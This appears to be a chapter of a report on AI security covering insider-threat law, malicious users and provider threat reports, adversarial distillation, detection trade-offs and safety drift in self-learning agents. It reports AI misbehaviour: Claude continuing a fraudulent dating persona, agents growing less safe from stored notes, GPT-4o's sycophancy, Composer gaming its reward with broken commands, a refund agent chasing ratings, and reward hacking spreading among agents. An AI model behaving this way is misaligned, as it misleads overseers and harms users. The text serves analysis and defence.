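A company can rewrite its own policies, as Anthropic did. The law adds some duties but mostly leaves the choice of measures to companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties". The framework must therefore cover insiders, but the law doesn't require two-person approval or limit how many people can have access. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally.

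New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can be up to $1 million. The reporting deadline helps only if the company notices the incident, and Google took 18 months to notice Ding.

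Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to protect unreleased weights against insiders as well as outside hackers. The measures it lists include background checks on people who could get access to the weights. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. It is not yet clear whether they will limit what employees and executives can do or only govern how companies document it.

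### What the measures cost

Security agencies commonly restrict sensitive work to citizens with a clearance. Thiergart argues that AI companies can't copy this, because an extremely high proportion of their technical staff are not US citizens and some may be irreplaceable. American clearances also take too long for such a fast-moving industry. Thiergart would accept anyone who wants to help and can pass a new kind of check, but nobody has designed one yet.

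American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. Excluding everyone from one country would also be unfair, because it would punish hundreds of honest people to stop perhaps one spy. It might not stop even that one, since a foreign service can recruit a citizen instead, as Cuba did with Montes. Nationality is still somewhat relevant, because a government can threaten an employee's relatives who live within its reach. But employees in that position are the likely victims, so the risk is a reason to offer them protection and to rely on measures that apply to everybody, such as two-person approval.

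Stricter measures also slow research. Thiergart thinks that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes, in which people know only what their own task requires, would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Few engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures of this kind, both on how much they help and on how much they cost. If only one company adopts them, it bears the expense and slower research while its competitors carry on as before.

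Surveillance can discourage whistleblowers, because an employee collecting evidence of a safety problem looks much like one collecting secrets to sell. Both open documents outside their usual work and may copy them. If a company monitored everything, it would know who had read the files on a danger that a newspaper later reported.

Anthropic's policy has some protection against this. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. At least one of the possible recipients is an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if the report is about that officer, a board member must also be an option. The company promises not to retaliate, and not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Employees can't easily test these promises in advance, and an anonymous form does little to reassure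 people whose computer activity is all logged centrally.

Anthropic used to share its full risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised the full text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest, because some of the material is so sensitive. This reduces the number of people who could leak that material. But Anthropic also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version is misleading, and there may now be fewer of them.

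## Malicious users

A malicious user is a person who uses a deployed system through its ordinary interface for a harmful purpose, even if the attempt fails, as when the system refuses to help with a fraud. Someone who passes on a chatbot's bad medical advice in good faith is not a malicious user, even if the advice causes harm. A company can vet its engineers and require them to get a colleague's approval, but it may know a customer only by an email address and a payment card.

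### Why purpose is hard to see

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. A tester asks a model for the same things a criminal would, such as code that exploits a flaw in a server. The tester isn't a malicious user, because the network's owner agreed to the test, but the AI provider has never seen the contract, and a criminal can claim to have one. In 2025, attackers using Google's Gemini model posed as students in hacking competitions, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*.

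The same person can do both legitimate and malicious security work, so "malicious" describes a use of the system better than it describes a person. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws. The payments of $2,000 and $5,000 supposedly came from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted.

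A safety researcher may spend all day trying to get dangerous answers out of a model so that its weaknesses can be fixed. That purpose isn't harmful, even if the work breaks the provider's terms of service. But the provider can't infer the researcher's motive from the conversations, as Anthropic found with its red-teamers.

A curious hobbyist who asks how a famous computer virus spread, and rebuilds it on an old laptop with no internet connection, isn't malicious either. The case gets harder if the hobbyist releases the virus on a school network to see what happens. They may not want to hurt anyone, but they know others will probably suffer and do it anyway. It seems reasonable to count this as a harmful purpose, since the experiment consists of doing the damage.

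A criminal who splits a task into innocent-looking parts is malicious from the first request, although no single request shows it. Anthropic found a close match in a network of fake dating apps aimed at Americans, where Claude played thousands of invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Users saw roughly three personas for every real person, and paid to keep chatting. The operators' instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the payments. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

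Providers therefore need evidence from outside the conversation, such as payment details, links between accounts and reports from victims. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds cases through its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources.

Most malicious users in the threat reports want help harming someone else. Others want to copy the system, and a few try to change what it learns.

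### Harming others

Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose methods and targets matched Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected one of the group's programs, AI agents rebuilt the program until the product no longer recognised it. Defenders have slowed attackers down by publishing new detection rules, but Anthropic thinks AI could now make this much less effective.

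Several criminals in the report appeared to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Another attacker used a stolen AI credential for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The account's rightful owner was a victim, so even an alarm that correctly detects misuse of an account can cast suspicion on the wrong person.

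In these cases, the AI mostly provided speed and labour. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the result as cheaper attacks rather than new ones. The change is still serious: according to Anthropic, individuals now attack many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

The best figure for the number of accounts comes from an earlier Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of these accounts, or about 560, used AI to make offensive tools such as malware.

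OpenAI's recent cases mostly involve fraud and propaganda. In August 2026 the company banned accounts belonging to scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet and blocked new registrations. The scammers had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and impersonating the police, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Later that month, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had hidden their location and promoted a think tank, some of whose supposed researchers said they had no connection with it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*).

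On 8 October, OpenAI announced bans on two more clusters of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. The Iranian operation had placed almost 100 articles under false names. The Russian one ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and OpenAI put it in Category 5, higher than any operation it had disrupted before. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them making campaign material with it. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees, who apparently had no idea they were working for Russians, did much of the published research. The Russian operation's high rating is therefore poor evidence of how much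 ChatGPT helped it.

Google also investigates break-ins at other companies, so it can find cases by starting with the victim. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes one such investigation, which found that an attacker had used an AI coding chatbot with prepared instructions to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. The software did its own troubleshooting, but Google said it had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets. This is compatible with Anthropic's report that AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations it describes, while humans still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

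### Copying the system

Distillation trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. It is a standard way to make small, cheap models, and companies routinely distil their own models. It becomes a security problem when a competitor secretly distils somebody else's model on a large scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this adversarial distillation and defines it as "systematic and unauthorized" use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another.

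Anthropic attributes campaigns it has detected since February 2026 to seven Chinese companies. It gives these figures for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
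| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day. Each account averaged about 860, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which few people could manage by hand. Moonshot's accounts would have been much harder to spot individually. They passed on almost 300,000 requests in ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day, and many honest customers send more than that. Moonshot's campaign becomes obvious only when someone notices that the accounts are connected.

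Moonshot's case also makes it harder to say who the user is. Anthropic says that Moonshot's own customers sent those requests to its Kimi model, and that Moonshot secretly forwarded them to Claude and returned Claude's answers. One customer, probably connected with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person's movements in Chengdu and didn't know that Claude was involved. Moonshot wanted training data and its customer wanted surveillance, so a single request could serve two harmful purposes.

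OpenAI has had similar trouble. On 30 September it disclosed a campaign, active since early July, to extract the private reasoning its models produce while working on a problem. The operators didn't break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign but offered no hard evidence. In November OpenAI said it was banning thousands of linked accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). By comparison, Anthropic banned 832 cyber accounts, an average of 16 a week.

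Both companies argue that distillation endangers the public as well as their profits, because a distilled model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI tested part of this argument by training two copies of the same small model. One learned from a stronger model's full reasoning, and the other from its final answers and the summaries that customers see. The first generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. This result supports OpenAI's decision to hide the reasoning, but it doesn't show how much danger a distilled model adds when other capable models already exist.

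Three US security agencies took up the companies' complaint on 8 September, accusing six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) adds that an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

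The Chinese officials are right about the technique, and distillation isn't itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. A student who trains a small model on Claude's answers may break a contract without being malicious. But the officials' answer doesn't address false identities, stolen payment cards or forwarding customers' private data to another company without telling them. The practice also isn't limited to China. Google (2026) reported that private companies "all over the world" have tried to extract its models.

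### What an attacker could gain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none and followed many standard security practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

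| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes are a small sample but a convincing one, because a model with a 75% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time.

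The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and it tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that was not yet public. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A customer attacking a real company would face both the safeguards and the company's defenders. The results are therefore better evidence of what the models can do without safeguards than of what customers can do today.

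A price of $168 per network would deter few people, so safeguards matter a lot. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to elicit forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 requests to Astra still succeeded, so providers also try to identify the people making such requests.

### Finding 1,000 accounts among 10 million

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 1,000 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest ones. It finds 950 offenders, which sounds excellent. But there are 9,999,000 honest accounts, and 0.5% of them is 49,995. The detector flags 50,945 accounts in all, and the share of these that are malicious is

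950 ÷ (950 + 49,995) ≈ 1.9%

That is about one in 54. False alarms outnumber real ones by even more than in the example of monitoring 5,000 employees. The table shows what would help.

| Malicious accounts caught | Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Offenders found | False alarms | Offenders among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 950 | 49,995 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 49,995 | 2.0% |
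| 95% | 0.05% | 950 | About 5,000 | 16% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 950 | About 1,000 | 49% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 600 | About 1,000 | 38% |

Reducing false alarms improves the result far more than catching every offender, which barely helps. A provider might prefer the detector in the last row, even though it misses 400 offenders, because staff could examine everyone it flags.

Reviewing all 50,945 accounts from the first example at ten minutes each would take about 8,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people. The reviewers would also make mistakes. If they wrongly banned only 2% of the honest customers, that would be about 1,000 bans, slightly more than the number of real offenders among the accounts.

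A second detector could first reduce the number of flagged accounts. If it caught 90% of the offenders among them and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest accounts, 855 offenders and about 500 honest customers would remain. That assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. Both would be likely to flag penetration testers and safety researchers, so the honest customers still flagged would disproportionately be people whose work protects others.

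Nobody knows the real number of malicious accounts. If it were 10,000 instead of 1,000, about 16% of the accounts flagged by the first detector would be malicious. A provider can estimate that share by examining a random sample of the flagged accounts, but only if its reviewers can recognise a harmful purpose.

Distillation is easier to detect in one respect, because it requires a huge number of exchanges. If several accounts share payment details and send similar requests, together they provide much more evidence than any one of them would alone. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer may leave only one suspicious conversation.

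### Bans, identity checks and vetted access

Banning everyone the first detector flagged would stop 950 offenders but also cut off almost 50,000 honest customers, some of whom may have built a business on the product. Many offenders would soon return. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic and OpenAI now try to ban whole networks of linked accounts at once, which makes it harder to return. But mistakes can also harm more people, since one wrong link could cut off everyone who shares a university's internet connection.

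A milder response does less damage when the detector is wrong. OpenAI makes its model refuse a wider range of risky cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and monitors those users more extensively. A wrongly flagged customer who only wants help with an essay might never notice, but a penetration tester would lose the help they were paying for.

When Anthropic's systems detect signs of abuse, such as reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, they can also require the user to verify their identity. Anthropic bans accounts that fail. In the example, if 5% of the honest people flagged could not or would not show identification, about 2,500 would lose access. Journalists protecting a source and dissidents hiding from their government have good reasons to refuse. People also tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and a breach would be far worse if the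 provider had attached their legal names to those conversations.

Identity checks are most useful against people who need thousands of accounts, since each account needs a separate believable identity. They are much weaker against a lone criminal with a clean record, because a passport doesn't show what its holder plans to do. Some criminals will also use a stolen identity.

Monitoring itself intrudes on privacy. While investigating Moonshot, Anthropic came across working passwords and internal code from several Chinese companies, sent by an engineer who had never chosen to deal with Anthropic. Investigators who search many conversations for harmful purposes will inevitably read a lot of private material.

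In a vetted-access programme, the provider blocks the most dangerous uses for everyone except people who can show that they need them, rather than searching millions of accounts for offenders. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5 to trusted partners works this way. Suppose 20,000 people apply, 20 of them are malicious, and vetting rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones. The programme would admit two malicious people and turn away about 1,000 honest ones.

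Those 1,000 would probably include many independent researchers and people at small firms, who lack a well-known employer to vouch for them. Excluding these defenders could give attackers an advantage over them. Vetting also doesn't control what happens to a login afterwards, as the leak of access to Mythos Preview through a contractor showed. But for a model that can break into a hardened network for $168, it seems better to make honest specialists apply than to rely on finding the criminals later. The case for vetting is much weaker for ordinary programming help, where few users are dangerous and nearly all would have to prove they are legitimate.

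### The limits of provider reports

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases are not typical and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Like the court cases about insiders, they show how harm happens but not how often, so they can't be used to estimate what share of misuse is espionage. A rise in bans doesn't prove that misuse is rising either, since the provider may have improved its detector or hired more investigators.

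Each provider also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. The operators of the fake dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and suggested replies. A single provider would find it hard to say how much its model contributed, or what the operators would have done without it.

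Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. This is encouraging, but while the safeguards may have worked, attackers may also have used other models, or Anthropic may have missed them. There is evidence for the first two explanations. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, gave up, and continued its campaign with an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

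The companies also have an interest in what they report. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the firms they accuse of distillation, and OpenAI has asked Congress for legislation and tighter export controls. The accusations may still be true, and Anthropic gives detailed figures, but outsiders can't check them against the logs.

Provider reports are least informative about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account. SiliconANGLE reports that Google saw suspected activity by an allegedly Chinese group running such models on hacked cloud computers, where no AI provider could monitor its requests. According to The Decoder, the best open-weight models trailed closed models by four to five months on a set of cyber tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. AISI, which ran the tests, cautions that open-weight models may not repeat closed models' more recent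 jumps in ability. If they do, people will be able to run models with similar hacking abilities on their own machines, where no provider can ban them.

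## What self-learning is, and how it changes a system without an attacker

A system that learns from use can come to behave worse than the version its provider tested, even if all its customers are honest and use it for ordinary work. Researchers call a gradual change of this kind drift.

### Four levels of learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems by where learning takes place. A frozen system carries nothing over from one message to the next. With in-context learning, a system uses what has happened so far in a conversation but loses it when the conversation ends. Storage-based learning adds an external store, such as a file of notes, that lasts between conversations. Parameter-based learning changes the system's own parameters, usually the model's weights.

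Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI assistant for a refund on shoes bought 40 days ago, although the shop's limit is 30 days. A frozen assistant would treat that message the same way on any day and from any customer. An assistant that learns in context would use the customer's earlier remark that the parcel came two weeks late, but the remark would not carry over to the next conversation.

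With storage-based learning, the assistant might write a note that it gave a refund and the customer left five stars. Weeks later, it could find the note and offer another customer a refund because of it. With parameter-based learning, the shop's software would adjust the weights to make highly rated replies more likely. The assistant would become more generous, and staff would find no note explaining why.

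Engineers also use "frozen" for weights that have stopped changing. Most chatbots have frozen weights but are not frozen systems in the sense used here, since they at least remember the current conversation.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe all four levels with one formal picture. Let *z* be the system's internal state, which includes the conversation, any notes and the weights. After each exchange, an update rule *U* produces the next state:

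new *z* = *U*(*z*, *x*, *y*, *r*)

The customer's message is *x*, the reply is *y*, and the feedback, such as a rating, is *r*. The system draws each reply from a probability distribution *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*), so the reply depends on the state *z* as well as the message. In a frozen system, *U* leaves *z* unchanged, so the distribution varies only with the message. At the other levels, *U* can change the conversation, the notes or the weights, and a real system may change several of these at once.

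Two copies of the same release can therefore come to behave differently as they serve different customers. A copy's replies also affect which messages it receives next. If the shop's assistant starts granting late refunds more readily, more customers will ask for them, which will give it more examples of refunds that earned good ratings.

Learning can also be private, affecting only the user it came from, or shared, in which case one person's conversations can change how the system treats everyone else. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on AI agents that learn on the job, gives an early example of shared learning in which several Claude Code agents work from the same CLAUDE.md file of plain-text notes.

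The essay puts more emphasis on whether people can read what the system has learned. They can read a file of notes, but they can learn almost nothing from a list of changed weights. According to the essay, the risks are much more severe when the changes are unreadable and the system can move arbitrarily far from the version its makers tested, though both conditions are matters of degree.

### Which products learn from use

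ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes. According to OpenAI, the model wrote them only during a chat, usually after a clear request, such as to remember a trip to Singapore. The user decided what to store, so this was arguably no more learning than filling in a settings form. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that builds up memory from past chats without a request, and a newer version followed in 2026.

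According to OpenAI's help pages, the details ChatGPT draws from past chats can now change as it updates what it keeps as helpful. Someone who has changed no settings may therefore get a different answer to the same question a few months later. This is storage-based learning, but the stored memory is only partly readable. OpenAI acknowledges that the page summarising a user's memory may leave things out, as Tom's Guide reports in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*.

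Skill files are saved instructions or programs that an agent can reuse. A skill file that an engineer writes and nobody changes works much like a system prompt. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems by whether the agent itself writes or revises material that later guides its actions. By that test, the same file becomes part of a self-learning system once the agent has permission to edit it.

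The hardest case is Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor retrains the model on its users' reactions. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's work with the current version and turns their reactions into a reward, a score that training is meant to increase. The score depends partly on whether users keep an edit or send an annoyed follow-up. Software then adjusts the weights, and Cursor tests the new checkpoint and releases it if the results are good.

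One cycle takes about five hours. The method showed benefits in a trial with Composer 1.5, where the edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count one-off fine-tuning or a provider's new versions as self-learning, because neither is continuous and autonomous. Composer partly resembles a series of new versions, since each checkpoint must pass tests before people use it and stays fixed while they do. But the cycle keeps repeating, and no engineer decides what the model will learn in each round, so it seems more sensible to count Composer as parameter-based learning with tests between the steps.

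Microsoft's Foundry platform gives people more control, and its process is closer to repeated fine-tuning. Dotson (2026) reports in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* that customers' experts can rate and comment on records of an agent's work, and that customers can train supported models on their own data. Teams measure the results of a change, and each improvement becomes the baseline for the next one.

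| System | What changes | Whose experience it learns from | Can people read what it learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory | Stored text | One user's | Partly |
| Agents sharing a notes file | Stored text | That of every agent using the file | Yes |
| Cursor's Composer | Weights, every few hours | Its users' as a group | No |
| Models trained through Foundry | Weights, when the customer chooses | One organisation's | No |

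There is no public evidence that any frontier model continuously changes its weights while in use. On 27 October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static". Cursor's Composer comes closest, but its version 2.5 builds on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5.

One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model already knew. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (early 2026) reports that researchers have known about this problem for over 35 years and that it still affects large models. Researchers are making progress, however. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) comments on a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a 27-billion-parameter model that can adjust its own weights. The researchers gave the model a deliberately damaged version of itself to repair. Frontier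 developers may be trying similar methods without having announced it.

### Agents that learn from harmless work

The most systematic experiments on drift come from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents collect experience only on harmless tasks, then gave them harmful ones. After a task, the agent's software stored a short lesson, such as advice to find an object before trying to use it. For each step of a new task, it retrieved the three most relevant lessons and added them to the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

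Zhao and colleagues used two existing frameworks. Agent Workflow Memory prepares its notes in advance and does not change them, while ReasoningBank keeps adding notes as the agent works. The agents gathered experience from 812 tasks on realistic websites or 269 in a simulated household. The harmful tests came from three benchmarks. BrowserART has 100 harmful tasks for web-browsing agents, Agent-SafetyBench supplied 657 more web cases, and SafeAgentBench supplied 269 dangerous household instructions.

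The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks on which each model behaved unsafely, before and after it received notes from Agent Workflow Memory.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
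| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, though some of these increases are small enough to be chance. Claude's rise on BrowserART, for example, was six tasks out of 100. If the notes made no difference and each comparison were an independent coin toss, all 21 would rise about once in two million tries. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share models and notes, but chance is still a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

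To test whether the longer prompt was simply confusing the models, Zhao and colleagues replaced ReasoningBank's notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART was 37% without notes, 38% with the extra instructions and 51% with the notes, so the increase came from the notes' content. The notes described how to get things done and contained almost nothing about when to stop. Retrieving more of them at a time made the agents even less safe.

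Part of the increase came from greater competence rather than less caution. In 38.9% of the cases where Claude switched from safe to unsafe behaviour on the household tasks, the notes had mainly fixed a problem with the format of its answers that had previously made it fail at the harmful task. The harm would be the same, but reminding the agent to be careful would not address the cause.

Storing examples of refusals kept unsafe behaviour down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. The experiments used models that are old by late 2026 and that behaved unsafely on many of the tasks even without notes. The experiments are therefore better evidence that harmless experience can reduce safety than of how much it would affect a current model.

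An earlier study, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger effect in a model that had started out very cautious. After a coding agent summarised strategies from ordinary software tasks for three rounds, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself raised the rate only to 66.9%.

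Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service agent much like the one in the shop example and tested its safety every ten rounds. It behaved steadily for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. By round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. They used only ten questions in each test, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but their logs show which exchange started it.

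Learning through changes to a model's weights had different effects. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself programming problems and learns from solving them. The models gradually became less safe over 200 training steps, although the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. A separate agent that had trained itself to operate a computer began following harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

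Chen and colleagues, who reviewed 683 papers, explain how harmless information can become dangerous when it is reused. In the shop, "this customer got a refund after 40 days" may be a true and harmless note. If the assistant turns it into a rule for all customers, the rule is wrong, and a program that applies it automatically could cost the shop a lot of money before anyone checks. Chen and colleagues stress that an update's success on one task is evidence that it is useful there, but does not authorize the agent to apply it more widely.

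### When users reward the wrong behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had changed the model's weights, and its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

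In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check, but it did not establish how much the ratings alone contributed.

OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before releasing the update. Its other tests looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because people in a small trial liked it. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it measured the same kind of approval that may have caused the problem.

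This was a new version from the provider, not continual learning as Pacchiardi and colleagues define it, but it is still relevant to Composer, which also learns from users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, because people trying to get work done will notice when a model only appears to help. They add that this holds only if the reward captures what users want. That condition can fail when people like an answer that is bad for them, as with the flattering GPT-4o.

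Cursor found two such failures in its coding model, Composer. It had been discarding examples in which Composer gave a tool a broken command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. This avoided a bad score. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases. It noticed the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and said that editing would have fallen sharply without the correction.

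### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault.

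Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of their earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Another experiment traced this increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

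Rejecting the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating, because they could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated as well.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second programming problem, none of 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this result doesn't show that one company's models are generally more honest.

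All of these agents had fixed weights and learned only from the text in their context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Ending the conversation therefore removed most of the increase. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and nobody knows how often real teams of agents encounter a faulty test like this one.

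### Why a note is easier to undo than a weight change

The agents studied by Zhao and colleagues and the refund agent studied by Shao and colleagues learned only through stored text, so deleting all their notes would return them to the state the researchers first tested. Clearing the shared record and starting new conversations would do the same for Vaid's agents. But the flattery in GPT-4o, Composer's tricks and the decline in the self-trained models were all in the models' weights.

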